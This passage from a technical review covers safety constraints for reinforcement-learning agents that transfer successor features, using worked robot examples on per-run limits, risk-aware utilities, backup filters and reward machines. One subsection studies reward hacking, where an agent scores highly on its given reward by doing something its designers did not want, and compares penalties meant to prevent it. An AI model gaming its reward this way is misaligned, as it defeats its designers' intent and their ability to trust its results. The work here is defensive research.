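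The constrained objective in these domains rewarded forward speed, provided that the agent moved backwards some of the time. Soft FB's results overlapped with FB's in all four domains. None of the experiments included a hazard, a cost limit like those in the previous section, or a count of violations.

### Representing everything that policies can achieve

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, obtain the missing mixtures differently, by computing the set Ψ(s) of all successor feature vectors that policies, including random policies, can achieve from state s. For the two floors, a library with one vector per policy holds the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), while Ψ holds the whole line between them, including the even split.

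The set obeys a recursion much like the one for ψ:

Ψ(s) = conv ∪ₐ [ φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ].

For each action, the update picks one achievable vector from each possible next state, discounts their average, and adds the features of the current step. It does this for every combination of vectors, then pools the results over actions and includes all their weighted averages (the convex hull, written "conv"). Each update multiplies the error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge.

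Once the designers have Ψ, they can find the best value for any weights w by taking the largest ψ·w in the set. They can also check whether any achievable point satisfies a cap, or search the set for the point with the least wear. Brantley and colleagues give an algorithm for matching a demonstrator's feature totals. If this target is outside Ψ, no policy can match it, and the robot can report that before it moves. Otherwise, the algorithm writes the target as a weighted average of points achievable by starting with particular actions, picks an action using those weights as probabilities, and computes a new target for the next state.

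Carrying the target forward solves a problem that GPI had with caps. In the workshop and kitchen example, a robot that aims for a total cost of 1 and incurs all of it on the workshop shortcut has a target of 0 left, so it takes the safe path in the kitchen. However, the robot matches the target only on average and only on the recorded features, so this method can miss combinations such as driving fast near people.

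The method needs an accurate model of the environment and can require a lot of computation, because an exact description of Ψ can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep only the outermost points in a fixed number of directions, up to 175 in their experiments. They tested this on a car climbing a hill, with 144 states and 9 features, and on an 18 × 18 grid with full or partial information about the agent's position. The recursion converged quickly, but some error remained in directions they had not optimised. This error was larger with more features or less information. The tests measured planning accuracy and included no safety constraint. A set with missing corners could also lead a robot to reject a target that it could achieve.

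The basis functions described earlier are a more compact alternative to listing corners. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) proves that weighted sums of these functions, plus a constant, can represent every successor measure in a given environment.

### Closeness to a trusted policy as a safety rule

The most direct safety use of these utilities is against reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on its given reward by doing something its designers did not want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalties for straying from a trusted base policy. A penalty on differences in action can miss large differences in where the agent goes, because one different choice at a lift can put the robot on another floor for the rest of the run. In simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic control, such a penalty never improved on the base policy's true reward. The paper reports better results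 from penalising divergence in the visit pattern, though this is harder to implement.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives contrary evidence. Its experiments use four small grid worlds, with ten training runs each, to compare a frozen safe policy, a policy that hacks the reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranks the policy trained on the true reward above both others.

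Suppose, for example, that the safe policy has an observed reward of 5 and a divergence of 0, a real improvement has 7 and 2, and a hack has 12 and 3. The improvement beats the safe policy only if 7 − 2λ > 5, so λ must be below 1. It beats the hack only if 7 − 2λ > 12 − 3λ, so λ must be above 5. No λ meets both conditions, so the objective never ranks the improvement first, and a better search over policies would not help.

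## Limits that must hold on every run

Caps on total cost and targets for the pattern of visits apply to averages over many runs. But a rule such as "hit the shelving at most five times per run" must hold on each run, and successor features contain no information about how runs differ.

### Two policies with the same successor features

Suppose the delivery robot has a feature that counts contacts with the shelving, and two stored policies for crossing a stockroom. Under the brushing policy, the robot touches a shelf exactly once on every run. Under the wedging policy, it touches nothing on 99% of runs, but on the other 1% it gets stuck against a shelf and hits it 100 times before working free. Without discounting, both policies average one contact per run. If their averages for the other features also match, the policies have the same ψ at the start of a run, so ψ·w gives them the same value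 for every w. But the wedging policy breaks a limit of five contacts per run on 1% of runs, while the brushing policy never breaks it.

Neither a penalty weight nor a cap on the expected total can separate these policies, because both are applied to ψ, which differs between the policies only once the robot is stuck. From there, ψ predicts many more contacts under the wedging policy, and generalized policy improvement (GPI) can switch to another stored policy if one would free the robot sooner. That prediction comes too late to help the robot choose a policy at the depot.

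A low cap on the average number of contacts does restrict how many runs can break the limit. Every run that breaks it has at least six contacts, so if contacts average m per run, at most m/6 of runs can break it, by Markov's inequality. To guarantee that no more than 1% of runs do, the designers would have to cap the average at 0.06. But that cap rules out the brushing policy, which averages one contact per run and never breaks the limit.

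Methods described as robust don't necessarily help with such limits. Nikulski and Jonsson's robust successor features handle changes in the dynamics. In grid tests with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, these features reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.7% for universal successor features. But the agent still picks the action with the highest expected return, so it would treat the two stockroom policies as equal.

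### Why "never" is a special case

The rule "never touch the shelving" is stricter than a limit of five contacts, but in one respect it suits successor features better. The number of contacts can't be negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of a contact is zero. This also holds with discounting, because every step still has a positive weight. "Never" is therefore equivalent to capping the expected total of one feature at zero, and the robot can check that cap with ψ alone.

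With exact successor features, the robot can combine policies under such a rule. At each state, it considers only pairs of an action and a stored policy with zero predicted contacts, and it takes the action from the pair with the highest reward value. That action causes no contact, and following the same stored policy from the next state also has zero predicted contacts, so the robot always has an allowed choice and never touches a shelf. By the same argument as in the original GPI theorem, it also earns at least as much reward as it would by sticking with any one allowed policy. A similar filter failed in the workshop and kitchen because the robot had already used up part of its cap, which cannot happen when the cap is zero.

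In practice, successor features are estimates, and a zero is hard to estimate. If a policy causes a contact on one run in 10,000, a log of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no contacts, which would make the estimated risk zero. Neural networks, by contrast, rarely output exactly zero, so the designers have to choose a tolerance. If the filter allows predictions up to 0.001, the robot could take an action with a 0.1% chance of contact, switch policies, and do the same on the next step. Over 500 steps, its chance of at least one contact could reach 39%.

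A cap of zero also violates an assumption behind Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee for an adjustable penalty weight λ. The guarantee assumes that some policy averages strictly fewer contacts than the cap, but no policy can average fewer than zero. With this cap, their update can never lower λ, because each contact raises it and a run without contacts leaves it unchanged.

The required λ can be very large. If a forbidden shortcut gains g and causes harm with probability p, taking it raises the robot's score whenever g is greater than λp, so λ must exceed g/p. For a gain of 0.5 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, λ must exceed 5,000. With a step size of 0.1, the robot would have to cause 50,000 accidents before the update raised λ to this level. SFT-CoP, the constrained version of GPI, avoids these accidents by using predicted costs to search for λ, but it needs a good estimate of a 1-in-10,000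 probability. At λ = 5,000, an error of 0.001 in the predicted harm changes the score by 5, ten times the shortcut's gain.

No fixed λ is high enough for every task. If the next task makes the same shortcut worth 100 times as much, λ must exceed 500,000.

### Risk-aware successor features

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, changed what the agent maximises. In place of the expected total reward, they used its entropic utility,

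U_β[R] = (1/β) log E[ e^(βR) ],

where R is the total reward of a run and β sets the attitude to risk. When β is negative, e^(βR) grows exponentially as R falls, so the worst runs dominate the average. As β approaches 0, the utility approaches the ordinary expected return. Suppose that each contact costs 1 point and the stockroom policies are otherwise the same. At β = −0.1, the brushing policy has a utility of −1 and the wedging policy has a utility of about −54.

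Gimelfarb and colleagues proved that GPI works for this utility. Suppose the agent estimates the utility of every stored policy to within ε and applies GPI to those estimates. For runs that end at step T, the new policy π then satisfies

U^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ U^πᵢ(s, a) − 2(T − h + 1)ε

at every step h. With discounting, the multiplier becomes 2/(1 − γ), as in the original theorem. A second theorem bounds the loss relative to the best possible policy by 2(T − h + 1)(δ + ε), where δ is the largest difference between the new reward and that of the nearest source task.

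The proof depends on a recursion in which the entropic utility of a run equals the utility of the next reward plus the utility of everything that follows, so an improvement at a later step always improves the utility of the whole run. Gimelfarb and colleagues point out that the entropic utility is the only one with both this recursion and the other properties they need.

The agent must take risk into account when it evaluates the stored policies, even if it already did so when it learned them. Gimelfarb and colleagues showed this on a 5 × 5 grid where 20% of moves go in a random direction and two types of trap end the run. Both types carried a penalty of 20 in one source task and no penalty in the other. In the target task, only one type carried the penalty. The researchers learned both source policies with β = −0.1. GPI combined them into the best risk-averse route when it also used β =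 −0.1, but not when it used expected returns.

If the score depends only on contacts, the exact utility limits how often runs can have many of them. For example, if the utility is −1 at β = −2, at most e⁻¹⁰ of runs, or about 0.005%, can have six or more contacts. But the robot's score also includes deliveries, and a large enough delivery reward can outweigh a higher risk of breaking the limit.

### Replacing the utility with a mean and a variance

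The entropic utility of a policy isn't linear in w, so the agent can't store it once and reuse it for new tasks. Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore approximate it by

ψ·w + (β/2) wᵀΣw.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature's total from run to run, and its other entries show which totals tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the return is wᵀΣw. Like ψ, Σ doesn't depend on the task, so the agent can evaluate a stored policy on any new w immediately.

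The approximation keeps only the first two terms of a series in β and can be inaccurate for rare disasters. The table uses β = −0.1 and adds a detour that touches no shelves but always takes long enough to lose 8 points.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Approximate utility | Exact utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing: one contact on every run | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wedging: 100 contacts on 1% of runs | −1 | 99 | −5.95 | −54 |
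| Detour: no contacts | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The approximation correctly ranks the brushing policy above the wedging policy, but it also ranks wedging above the detour, even though the detour is much better under the exact utility. The GPI theorem still applies, but its ε has to include the approximation error, which is about 48 here.

The agent can learn Σ with another recursion. Let d be the difference between the ψ it predicted and the features it then observed plus the discounted ψ of the next state. Then

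Σ(s, a) = E[ ddᵀ + γ²Σ(s′, π(s′)) ].

Because d depends on ψ, errors in ψ carry over into Σ. In the experiments with neural networks, this method failed to learn the variance correctly. Gimelfarb and colleagues instead used C51, which learns a 51-bin histogram of returns. They learned one histogram per feature and computed the variances from those, ignoring the covariances.

Ignoring covariances gives the wrong total variance when two hazards are correlated. Suppose each hazard causes either 0 or 10 contacts on a run, with equal probability. Each has a variance of 25, so adding the variances gives 50. If both hazards always cause contacts on the same runs, the total is 0 or 20 and its variance is 100. If every run has contacts from exactly one hazard, the total is always 10 and its variance is 0.

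### What the risk-aware agents did

Gimelfarb and colleagues added random hazards to the two environments from the original successor-features work. In the four-room version, each step in a trap cell had a 5% chance of triggering a failure, which subtracted 2 points and ended the run. The agents faced 128 tasks of 20,000 steps each, and the results are averages over 30 repetitions. With β = −2, failures per task gradually fell, while agents using ordinary successor features failed slightly more often as the tasks went on.

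The added caution moderately reduced the risk-aware agent's total reward, by about 25% as β went from 0 to −4. A competing method that also reused old policies and penalised volatile rewards lost about 75% of its reward over the same range and generally failed more often.

In the second environment, the simulated arm, 6 of the 12 targets lay at the centre of a risky region with a radius of 0.06, where each step had a 3.5% chance of a 3-point penalty. An agent that maximizes only expected reward should enter these regions, because moving from the edge to the centre gains 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 points per step, while the expected penalty is only 0.035 × 3 = 0.105. The risk-aware agent usually stayed just outside them, and it had considerably fewer failures on the 8 test targets than the risk-neutral version.

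Gimelfarb and colleagues' agent had slightly more failures than a risk-aware agent without successor features, except at β = −4, where the two were equal. They suggest this is because their agent reached the test targets and so spent its time close to the danger, while the other agent often didn't find them. Neither environment set a limit for each run. The results show that penalising variance can make failures rarer, but it is not enough to enforce a limit of five per run.

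### Variance also counts good luck

Feng and colleagues object that a variance penalty discourages uncertain rewards as well as uncertain costs. They modified the four-room environment so that some objects gave a positive reward with 5% probability. The risk-aware agent avoided these objects, but SFT-CoP did not.

Suppose an object gives 10 points with 5% probability and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 4.75, so at β = −2 the approximate utility is 0.5 − 4.75 = −4.25. The agent avoids the object even if collecting it carries no penalty or risk. The exact entropic utility is about +0.03, and it can never be negative here because a run with the object is always at least as good as a run without it. Much of the objection is therefore about the approximation. The exact utility is still far below the mean of 0.5, so a short detour would be enough to make the agent skip the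 object.

A variance penalty can also miss harm that is certain. A policy that hits the shelving 100 times on every run has zero variance, so only the mean counts against it. Feng and colleagues point out that a constraint on expected cost also covers risks that the variance of the return doesn't capture.

Feng and colleagues also tested rare hazards, using the original probabilities of 5% and 3.5%, and found the two methods about equally safe. A cap on expected cost can therefore do as well as a variance penalty at reducing rare failures overall. But it doesn't distinguish a policy that fails once per run from one that has the same average number of failures, all on a few runs.

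### Learning how totals vary from run to run

Many safety engineers prefer to measure risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, the brushing policy averages −1 and the wedging policy −100. Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't easily handle CVaR, because CVaR depends on percentiles rather than a mean and a variance.

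An agent that learns only expected returns can't handle such a limit either. *Value Flows* (2025) tests several methods on a small replacement problem, where never replacing gives the best average return but leaves the agent with a very uncertain reward at the end. Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best average return but never learned the risk-sensitive one. Two methods that learn the distribution of returns found the best policy for the worst 10% of runs after about 600 training steps. C51, which Gimelfarb and colleagues used for their histograms, did not find it within 5,000. These methods learn the distribution for one reward at a time, so they must start again for each new task.

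*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. Its distributional successor measure keeps runs separate instead of averaging over them as the ordinary successor measure does. For the wedging policy, it would show that the robot spends no time against the shelving on 99% of runs and a lot of time there on the other 1%.

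Write M(x) for the shares of discounted time that a single random run from state x spends in each state. Wiltzer and colleagues show that the return of that run is

R = (1/(1 − γ)) × (the average reward under M(x)).

M doesn't depend on the reward, so once the agent has learned how M varies, it can work out the full distribution of returns for any new reward on states. The reward can include thresholds and combinations because it doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features. The designers can use the distribution to compute CVaR or the probability that a run's total exceeds a limit.

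The agent learns M from another recursion. M(x) has the same distribution as

(1 − γ) × (all time in x) + γM(x′),

where x′ is the random next state. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge, with the error shrinking by a factor of at least γ each time. The older way to get a distribution for a new reward was to learn a model of single steps and simulate many runs with it. They report that their method is substantially more accurate, because it doesn't compound small errors from step to step.

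A computer can't store the whole distribution, so a fixed number of generative models approximate it, each representing an equal share of the runs. The number of models limits how rare an event the agent can account for. With 50 models, each represents 2% of runs, so a disaster on 1% of runs has no model of its own.

The method also requires the reward to be fixed once the state is known. A trap that fires at random breaks this condition, but designers can restore the condition by treating a failure as a separate state. Gimelfarb and colleagues did this in the four-room environment for a similar reason.

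Discounting causes another mismatch, because a limit of five contacts counts every contact in full, while a discounted total gives later contacts less weight. At γ = 0.99, six contacts in a row from step 100 add up to about 2.1 after discounting, while three at the start add up to about 3.0. A limit on the discounted total could reject the run with three contacts and allow the run with six. "Never" is again an exception, since any contact makes the discounted total positive.

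Even an exact distributional successor measure only evaluates policies. The robot can compare the policies in its library, choose the one least likely to break the limit, and follow it to the end of the run. To switch policies during a run, it also needs a count of the contacts it has already had. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method for finding policies, not just evaluating them.

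### Backup controllers and action filters

Designers can also enforce a limit outside the value function. A filter checks each action before the robot takes it, and if the action could lead to a violation, a backup controller takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

Suppose the robot can drive at 2 metres per second and brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. The filter overrides any action that would bring the robot closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. If the model of the brakes is right and the obstacle stays put, the robot never hits it on any run. This holds whatever the task weights are, because the filter doesn't use them, so the designers don't need to find a penalty above g/p. But the guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking force, for example, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and a filter set for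 2 metres acts too late.

Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combined successor features with a backup controller. In their main test, a simulated satellite had to inspect another without crashing or wasting fuel. They gave each successor feature its own network, which they call stacking, and trained the agent with the backup controller switched on. After 7.5 million training steps, the stacked agent used 12.3 units of fuel per run, while an agent whose features shared their encoders used 40.8. After 10 million steps, the figures were 29.5 and 48.4, with wide variation between runs. Fuel use was up to 18 times lower than with a standard method that doesn't use successor features.

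The agents differed in size, which could explain part of the improvement. The stacked agent had about 9.4 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the version with shared encoders and 26 times as many as the standard agent. Cannon and colleagues also focus on fuel use, so their results are better evidence about efficiency under a backup controller than about how often a limit fails.

Another reason to train with the backup controller switched on is that when a filter replaces an action, the robot ends up somewhere its own action would not have taken it. If the robot learned ψ without the filter, its predictions are wrong where the filter intervenes, and the GPI theorem no longer guarantees an improvement in reward. The safety guarantee still holds because it does not depend on ψ.

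Filters can also fail badly when conditions change. *DiffCVaR* (2026) compares several methods for steering among obstacles after raising the number of obstacles to 30. Ordinary reinforcement learning collided on 57.6% of runs, and adding what appears to be a conventional safety filter reduced this only to 51.8%. The paper's own method includes a limit on CVaR in the condition that actions must satisfy, and adjusts the level of risk as it runs. It collided on 7.8% of runs, but its runs took about 2.6 times as long as those with the conventional filter. With larger obstacles instead of more of them, the collision rates were 50.4%, 41.8% and 3.2%, so even the best method fell well short of guaranteeing a limit on every run.

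### A guarantee that survives a change of system

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much of a safety guarantee is left when a policy moves from a simplified model to the real system. They study systems such as a quadrotor drone, whose tilt affects its position but not the reverse. They train a policy on a model in which the policy sets the tilt directly. On the real drone, a separate low-level controller moves the drone toward the tilt that the policy outputs.

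To count as safe, the drone must stay inside a safe region for all T steps of a run with probability at least 1 − δ. During training, every step outside the region has a cost of 1, and the expected undiscounted total is capped at δ. A run that leaves the region has a total of at least 1, so the probability of leaving can't exceed δ.

This is Markov's inequality again, and it can be very conservative. If a drone that leaves the safe region typically stays outside for 20 steps, a cap of 0.05 allows it to leave on only one run in 400. However, because the cap is on an expected total, an agent with a feature for "outside the safe region" could check it with undiscounted successor features, although Rabiei and colleagues don't use them.

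For the real drone, they prove that the probability of staying safe for the whole run is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + kD)/(1 − α).

L measures how strongly an error in tilt changes the drone's next position, and e₀ is the tilt error at the start. The low-level controller determines α, the fraction of an error that remains after one step, and k, the new error per unit of change in the requested tilt. D is an upper limit on the total expected change in requested tilt over the run.

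For example, if δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.02, k = 0.1, α = 0.5 and D = 1, the drone stays safe with a probability of at least 96.6%. If D rises to 10, because the run is longer or has more turns, the bound falls to 78.6%. If the controller also leaves 90% of the error after each step, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing.

The designers need to know these constants, or at least upper limits for them. The simplified model must also predict the drone's movement correctly whenever the drone's actual tilt matches the requested tilt. A gust that blows only near one corner of a building and tips the drone would break the assumption that position doesn't affect tilt. "Zero-shot" here refers to a change of system, not a new task. If the reward changes, Rabiei and colleagues' method has to solve the constrained training problem again.

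## Costs that depend on what happened earlier

Under a limit of five contacts per run, a robot that has already touched the shelving four times has fewer contacts left than one that has touched it once, even if both are in the same place. Other safety rules also depend on the past. For example, the managers of a building with a laboratory might bar a delivery robot that has handled a contaminated sample from entering the kitchen until it has used a wash station.

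### One doorway with two costs

Driving from the hall into the kitchen is harmless if the robot is clean and a violation if it is contaminated. The location, action and next location are the same in both cases, so any function of the transition, linear or not, gives the same cost.

Suppose the robot is in the hall, contaminated, and gets a reward of 10 for delivering lunch to the kitchen. It can drive straight in, which takes one step, or go to the wash station, return to the hall and enter the kitchen on the third step. Let γ = 0.9 and let p be the penalty for entering the kitchen, whether the robot is clean or contaminated. Driving straight in is worth 10 − p, and washing first is worth 0.81 × (10 − p). If p is below 10, the robot drives straight in. If p is above 10, both values are negative and the robot stays out of the kitchen even when the robot is clean, so no value of p makes it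 wash and then deliver.

### Adding a memory to the state

The standard fix starts by writing the rule as a finite automaton, which is a short list of memory states and the events that cause a switch from one to another. The kitchen rule needs two memory states.

| Memory | Handles a contaminated sample | Uses the wash station | Enters the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Becomes contaminated | Stays clean | Stays clean, cost 0 |
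| Contaminated | Stays contaminated | Becomes clean | Stays contaminated, cost 1 |

An automaton that also outputs rewards or costs is called a reward machine. *FORM* (2025) describes the machine's state as an external memory for tasks with non-Markovian rewards. Designers can also write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines can express any property of finite runs that LTL can.

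The next step is to add the memory u to the robot's ordinary state s, so that its state becomes the pair (s, u). Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, define the combined process. The robot's movement determines the next location s′ as before. A labelling function L then lists the events that are true there, and the automaton's transition rule δ gives the next memory:

u′ = δ(u, L(s′)).

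The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the pair contains everything that the cost depends on.

Finally, the designers define features on the pairs. Here one feature counts deliveries, and the other is 1 when the robot enters the kitchen while contaminated. With a penalty of 6 for doing so, the choices in the hall are as follows.

| Memory | Route | Successor features | Value with w = (10, −6) |
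|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Straight in | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Clean | Wash first | (0.81, 0) | 8.1 |
| Contaminated | Straight in | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Contaminated | Wash first | (0.81, 0) | 8.1 |

The robot now drives straight in when it is clean and washes first when it is contaminated. The cost is linear again, and the theorem for generalized policy improvement (GPI) applies unchanged to the pairs. The designers can also turn the penalty into a ban by allowing only choices whose expected total for the second feature is zero.

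All of this depends on the labelling function. If the robot fails to detect that a sample is contaminated, its memory stays at "clean" and it drives into the kitchen with no predicted cost.

Each independent yes-or-no rule can also double the number of states, so k rules multiply it by up to 2^k. Ten rules would turn a grid with 104 cells into as many as 106,496 pairs of cell and memory state, although some may never occur. If the robot's memory has no effect on how it moves, it doesn't need separate experience for each pair, because one observed step can update the values for every memory state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compare their method with one that does this, called counterfactual reward machines. This saves data, but the robot still has to represent a value for every pair.

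### A budget is also a memory

The same construction works when the memory is a number. For a limit of five contacts per run, the robot starts with a budget of 5 and subtracts 1 for each contact. The limit then becomes a rule that the robot must never touch the shelving when the budget is 0. Successor features can check this rule because it bans one kind of transition.

The brushing and wedging policies from the stockroom have the same ordinary successor features at the start of a run. We can tell them apart if we add the budget and a feature that is 1 the first time the robot makes a contact with no budget left. Without discounting, the expected total of this feature is the probability of breaking the limit, which is 0 for the brushing policy and 0.01 for the wedging policy.

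A budget also fixes the filter that failed in the workshop and kitchen example, where the cap was 1 and each shortcut cost 1. The workshop shortcut reduces the budget to 0, so the filter rejects the second shortcut. But this budget enforces the cap on every run, so the robot couldn't meet an average of 2 by alternating between a route that costs 4 and a route that costs 0. The first route would exceed the budget every time.

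If costs aren't whole numbers, the budget has to be tracked in smaller steps. A budget of 5 in steps of 0.1 has 51 levels, plus one state to record that the robot has exceeded it, so the 104-cell grid would have 5,408 pairs of cell and budget state. If the designers round, they should round each cost up, because rounding down could let the robot exceed the cap undetected.

### What the stored successor features leave out

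The repair is straightforward for a robot that learns from scratch. It is harder for a robot that transfers stored policies, because it learned those policies and their successor features ψ on locations alone, before anyone wrote the kitchen rule.

Suppose one stored policy always visits the wash station and then the kitchen, and another always visits them in the reverse order. Without discounting, both have an expected total of one wash and one kitchen visit, so their ψ is the same. If the robot starts contaminated, only the second policy breaks the rule. Discounting changes the totals, but they still don't generally determine the order of events.

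Switching the weights so that kitchen entries are penalized only while the robot is contaminated does not work with the old ψ, because ψ·w applies the current weights to the whole future. While the robot is contaminated, ψ·w would include the same penalty for entering the kitchen after a wash as before it. The robot would again compare 10 − p with 0.81 × (10 − p) and never wash first.

If the designers kept logs of the robot's runs, they could add the memory to the logs and learn new successor features for the old policies. Once these are accurate, GPI can switch between the old policies according to the robot's memory, even though none of those policies takes it into account. But the designers would have to relearn ψ for every new rule, which transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

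The old predictions, ψ, can be reused if they cover only a stretch of the run in which the memory stays the same. For example, if the wash station is closed, a contaminated robot stays contaminated, so every later kitchen visit is a violation and a fixed weight penalizes these visits correctly.

### Planning with a basis of policies

Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) build their method around such stretches in *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*. They choose a set of exit states, where something relevant to a task can happen, and each stored policy runs only until it reaches one of them. Each exit has one feature, which equals 1 when the robot arrives there. A policy's successor features therefore predict which exit it will reach first, discounted by the time it takes.

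The laboratory robot's exits could be the sample bench, the wash station and the kitchen door. Its memory can change only at an exit, so the same successor features are valid whether the robot is clean or contaminated.

Kuric and colleagues then learn a convex coverage set, which *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) defines as a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every linear task. Here a linear task is any assignment of values to the exits, so the set contains an optimal policy for every such assignment.

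When somebody supplies an automaton, the robot works out what each exit is worth in each memory state. Let r_j(u) be the immediate reward or cost of reaching exit e_j with memory u, and let u_j be the memory afterwards. Then

w_j(u) = r_j(u) + γV(u_j, e_j),

V(u, e) = max over i and a of ψ^πᵢ(e, a)·w(u).

The first line computes the value of an exit as the reward the robot gets there plus the reward it can still get afterwards. The second line finds the best stored policy for those values. The robot repeats both steps until the values stop changing, then applies GPI with the weights w(u) for its current memory.

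In the kitchen example, a clean robot at the wash station needs two steps to deliver lunch, so V(clean, wash) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. For a contaminated robot, reaching the wash station is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while reaching the kitchen is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot washes first. This choice requires no new successor features. Planning takes little compute because it covers only combinations of exits and memory states. Three exits and two memory states give 6 combinations, compared with 208 pairs of cells and memory states on the 104-cell grid.

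Kuric and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best solution to the whole task as learning converges, even when actions have random results. They compare it with Q-learning and with the Logical Options Framework, an earlier method that also plans over learned policies. When movement is uncertain, one policy per subgoal may not be enough. The fastest policy for reaching the wash station might take the robot close to the kitchen door, and the robot would sometimes slip through. A contaminated robot needs a slower policy that keeps it away from the door. The coverage set contains such a policy if the designers included negative values for the kitchen exit when they built the set.

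The method can therefore express the kitchen rule in principle, provided that the designers defined the kitchen door as an exit from the beginning. If they left it out, a policy could drive through the kitchen on its way to another exit, and ψ would not show this.

Di Ventura and colleagues would not count this as zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the robot plans at test time. The distinction matters little to a designer if the planning involves six numbers. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* offers a different extension, a more flexible way of combining policies that can solve some classes of non-linear tasks optimally. Its proof does not cover every task that an automaton can describe.

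### Skill Machines

Nangue Tasse and colleagues designed their method with prohibitions in mind. Their agent learns one "skill primitive" for each proposition, such as "at the wash station". A primitive is a value function whose inputs include the combination of propositions that should be true when the agent stops. The agent can combine primitives with logical operators instead of weights. It takes the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and", and it reverses the scale for "not".

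To handle prohibitions, the designers declare some propositions as constraints before training. Each constraint adds a yes-or-no flag to the agent's state, and the flag switches on if the proposition changes during the current stage of the task. Reaching the wash station with the kitchen flag off and reaching it with the flag on are then separate outcomes, and the agent can aim for the first. The flags reset when the automaton moves to a new state, so a prohibition can apply in one stage and not in the next, as the kitchen rule requires.

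Given a new task, the agent plans over the automaton to find the most valuable next event and the events that would make success impossible. It then combines its primitives into a skill that pursues the valuable event and avoids the harmful ones. This needs no further learning, but the agent does have to learn more if a rule about the kitchen is added after training and nobody had declared the kitchen as a constraint.

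The main guarantee is that the agent completes the task and respects its constraints. It assumes that movement is deterministic, that the primitives are exact, and that the agent can bring about every event in the automaton from every state. For a prohibition to hold, the agent must also be able to bring about these events without violating it. If the only route to the wash station leads through the kitchen, every action has a value of zero, so staying out of the kitchen is valued no more highly than entering it.

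Random movement would weaken the guarantee because the robot receives a time-discounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Suppose a short route finishes on the third step but carries a 10% chance that the robot slides into the kitchen, and a safe route finishes on the fifth. At γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, and the safe one about 0.66, so the robot takes the short one.

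The first experiment used an office grid with 120 positions and four tasks, such as bringing coffee and mail to the office, all of which forbade breaking decorations. The researchers trained 11 primitives for 100,000 steps and reused them on every task. The combined primitives performed near-optimally from the start. Ordinary Q-learning had 400,000 steps in each experiment and never learned the hardest task. The researchers reported average rewards over 60 runs but not how many decorations the agents broke, and the agents took random actions 10% of the time during evaluation.

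In a second environment, the agent saw only images and had to collect objects. Its average reward was close to optimal, but small errors in the primitives compounded and sometimes caused failures on the two hardest tasks, one of which was to collect blue objects or squares but never blue squares.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested what happens when the reachability assumption is false. In one task, the plan required the agent to be in two places at once, because this would have finished the task in a single move of the automaton. The agent failed completely at first, but it found the optimal policy after further learning in the environment.

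### Prohibitions as hard constraints

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) treats a prohibition separately from the reward. Its method, GenZ-LTL, turns an LTL formula into an automaton and gives the agent one subgoal at a time. Each subgoal consists of an event to bring about and a set of events to avoid. A contaminated robot's subgoal would be "reach the wash station, avoid the kitchen".

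The agent learns an ordinary value for reaching the goal and a second value for safety,

V_h(s) = the maximum of h over all later states,

where h is above zero in an unsafe state and at or below zero in a safe one. One bad state makes V_h positive, and no number of good states can average it away. Successor features can't supply V_h, because they predict sums, and a weighted sum does not determine a maximum. GenZ-LTL doesn't use them.

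To handle new combinations, the method merges the sensor readings for all the forbidden places into one reading and keeps another for the goal, so the policy only has to distinguish what to approach from what to avoid. This requires the agent to have similar sensors for every type of place. The designers must therefore have anticipated that the agent would need to detect the kitchen, though they need not have anticipated that the kitchen would be forbidden.

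Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on 16 complex tasks, half on a small grid and half with a simulated robot moving among coloured zones. They ran each task 500 times. GenZ-LTL's average success rate was between 95% and 99% across four groups of tasks, and its violation rate was at most 2% on every task. DeepLTL, which gives its policy the whole sequence of subgoals, had average success rates between 76% and 91%. In a harder test, the agents had to obey a permanent prohibition on runs ten times as long as those in training. GenZ-LTL had no violations on the grid. In the zones, DeepLTL broke the prohibition on 13% to 39% of runs and GenZ-LTL on 3% to 7%, so a learned policy can still break a constraint that is "hard" in the training objective.

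The method also chooses subgoals greedily. It can switch to another subgoal if one takes too long, but an early choice can still make an otherwise achievable task impossible.

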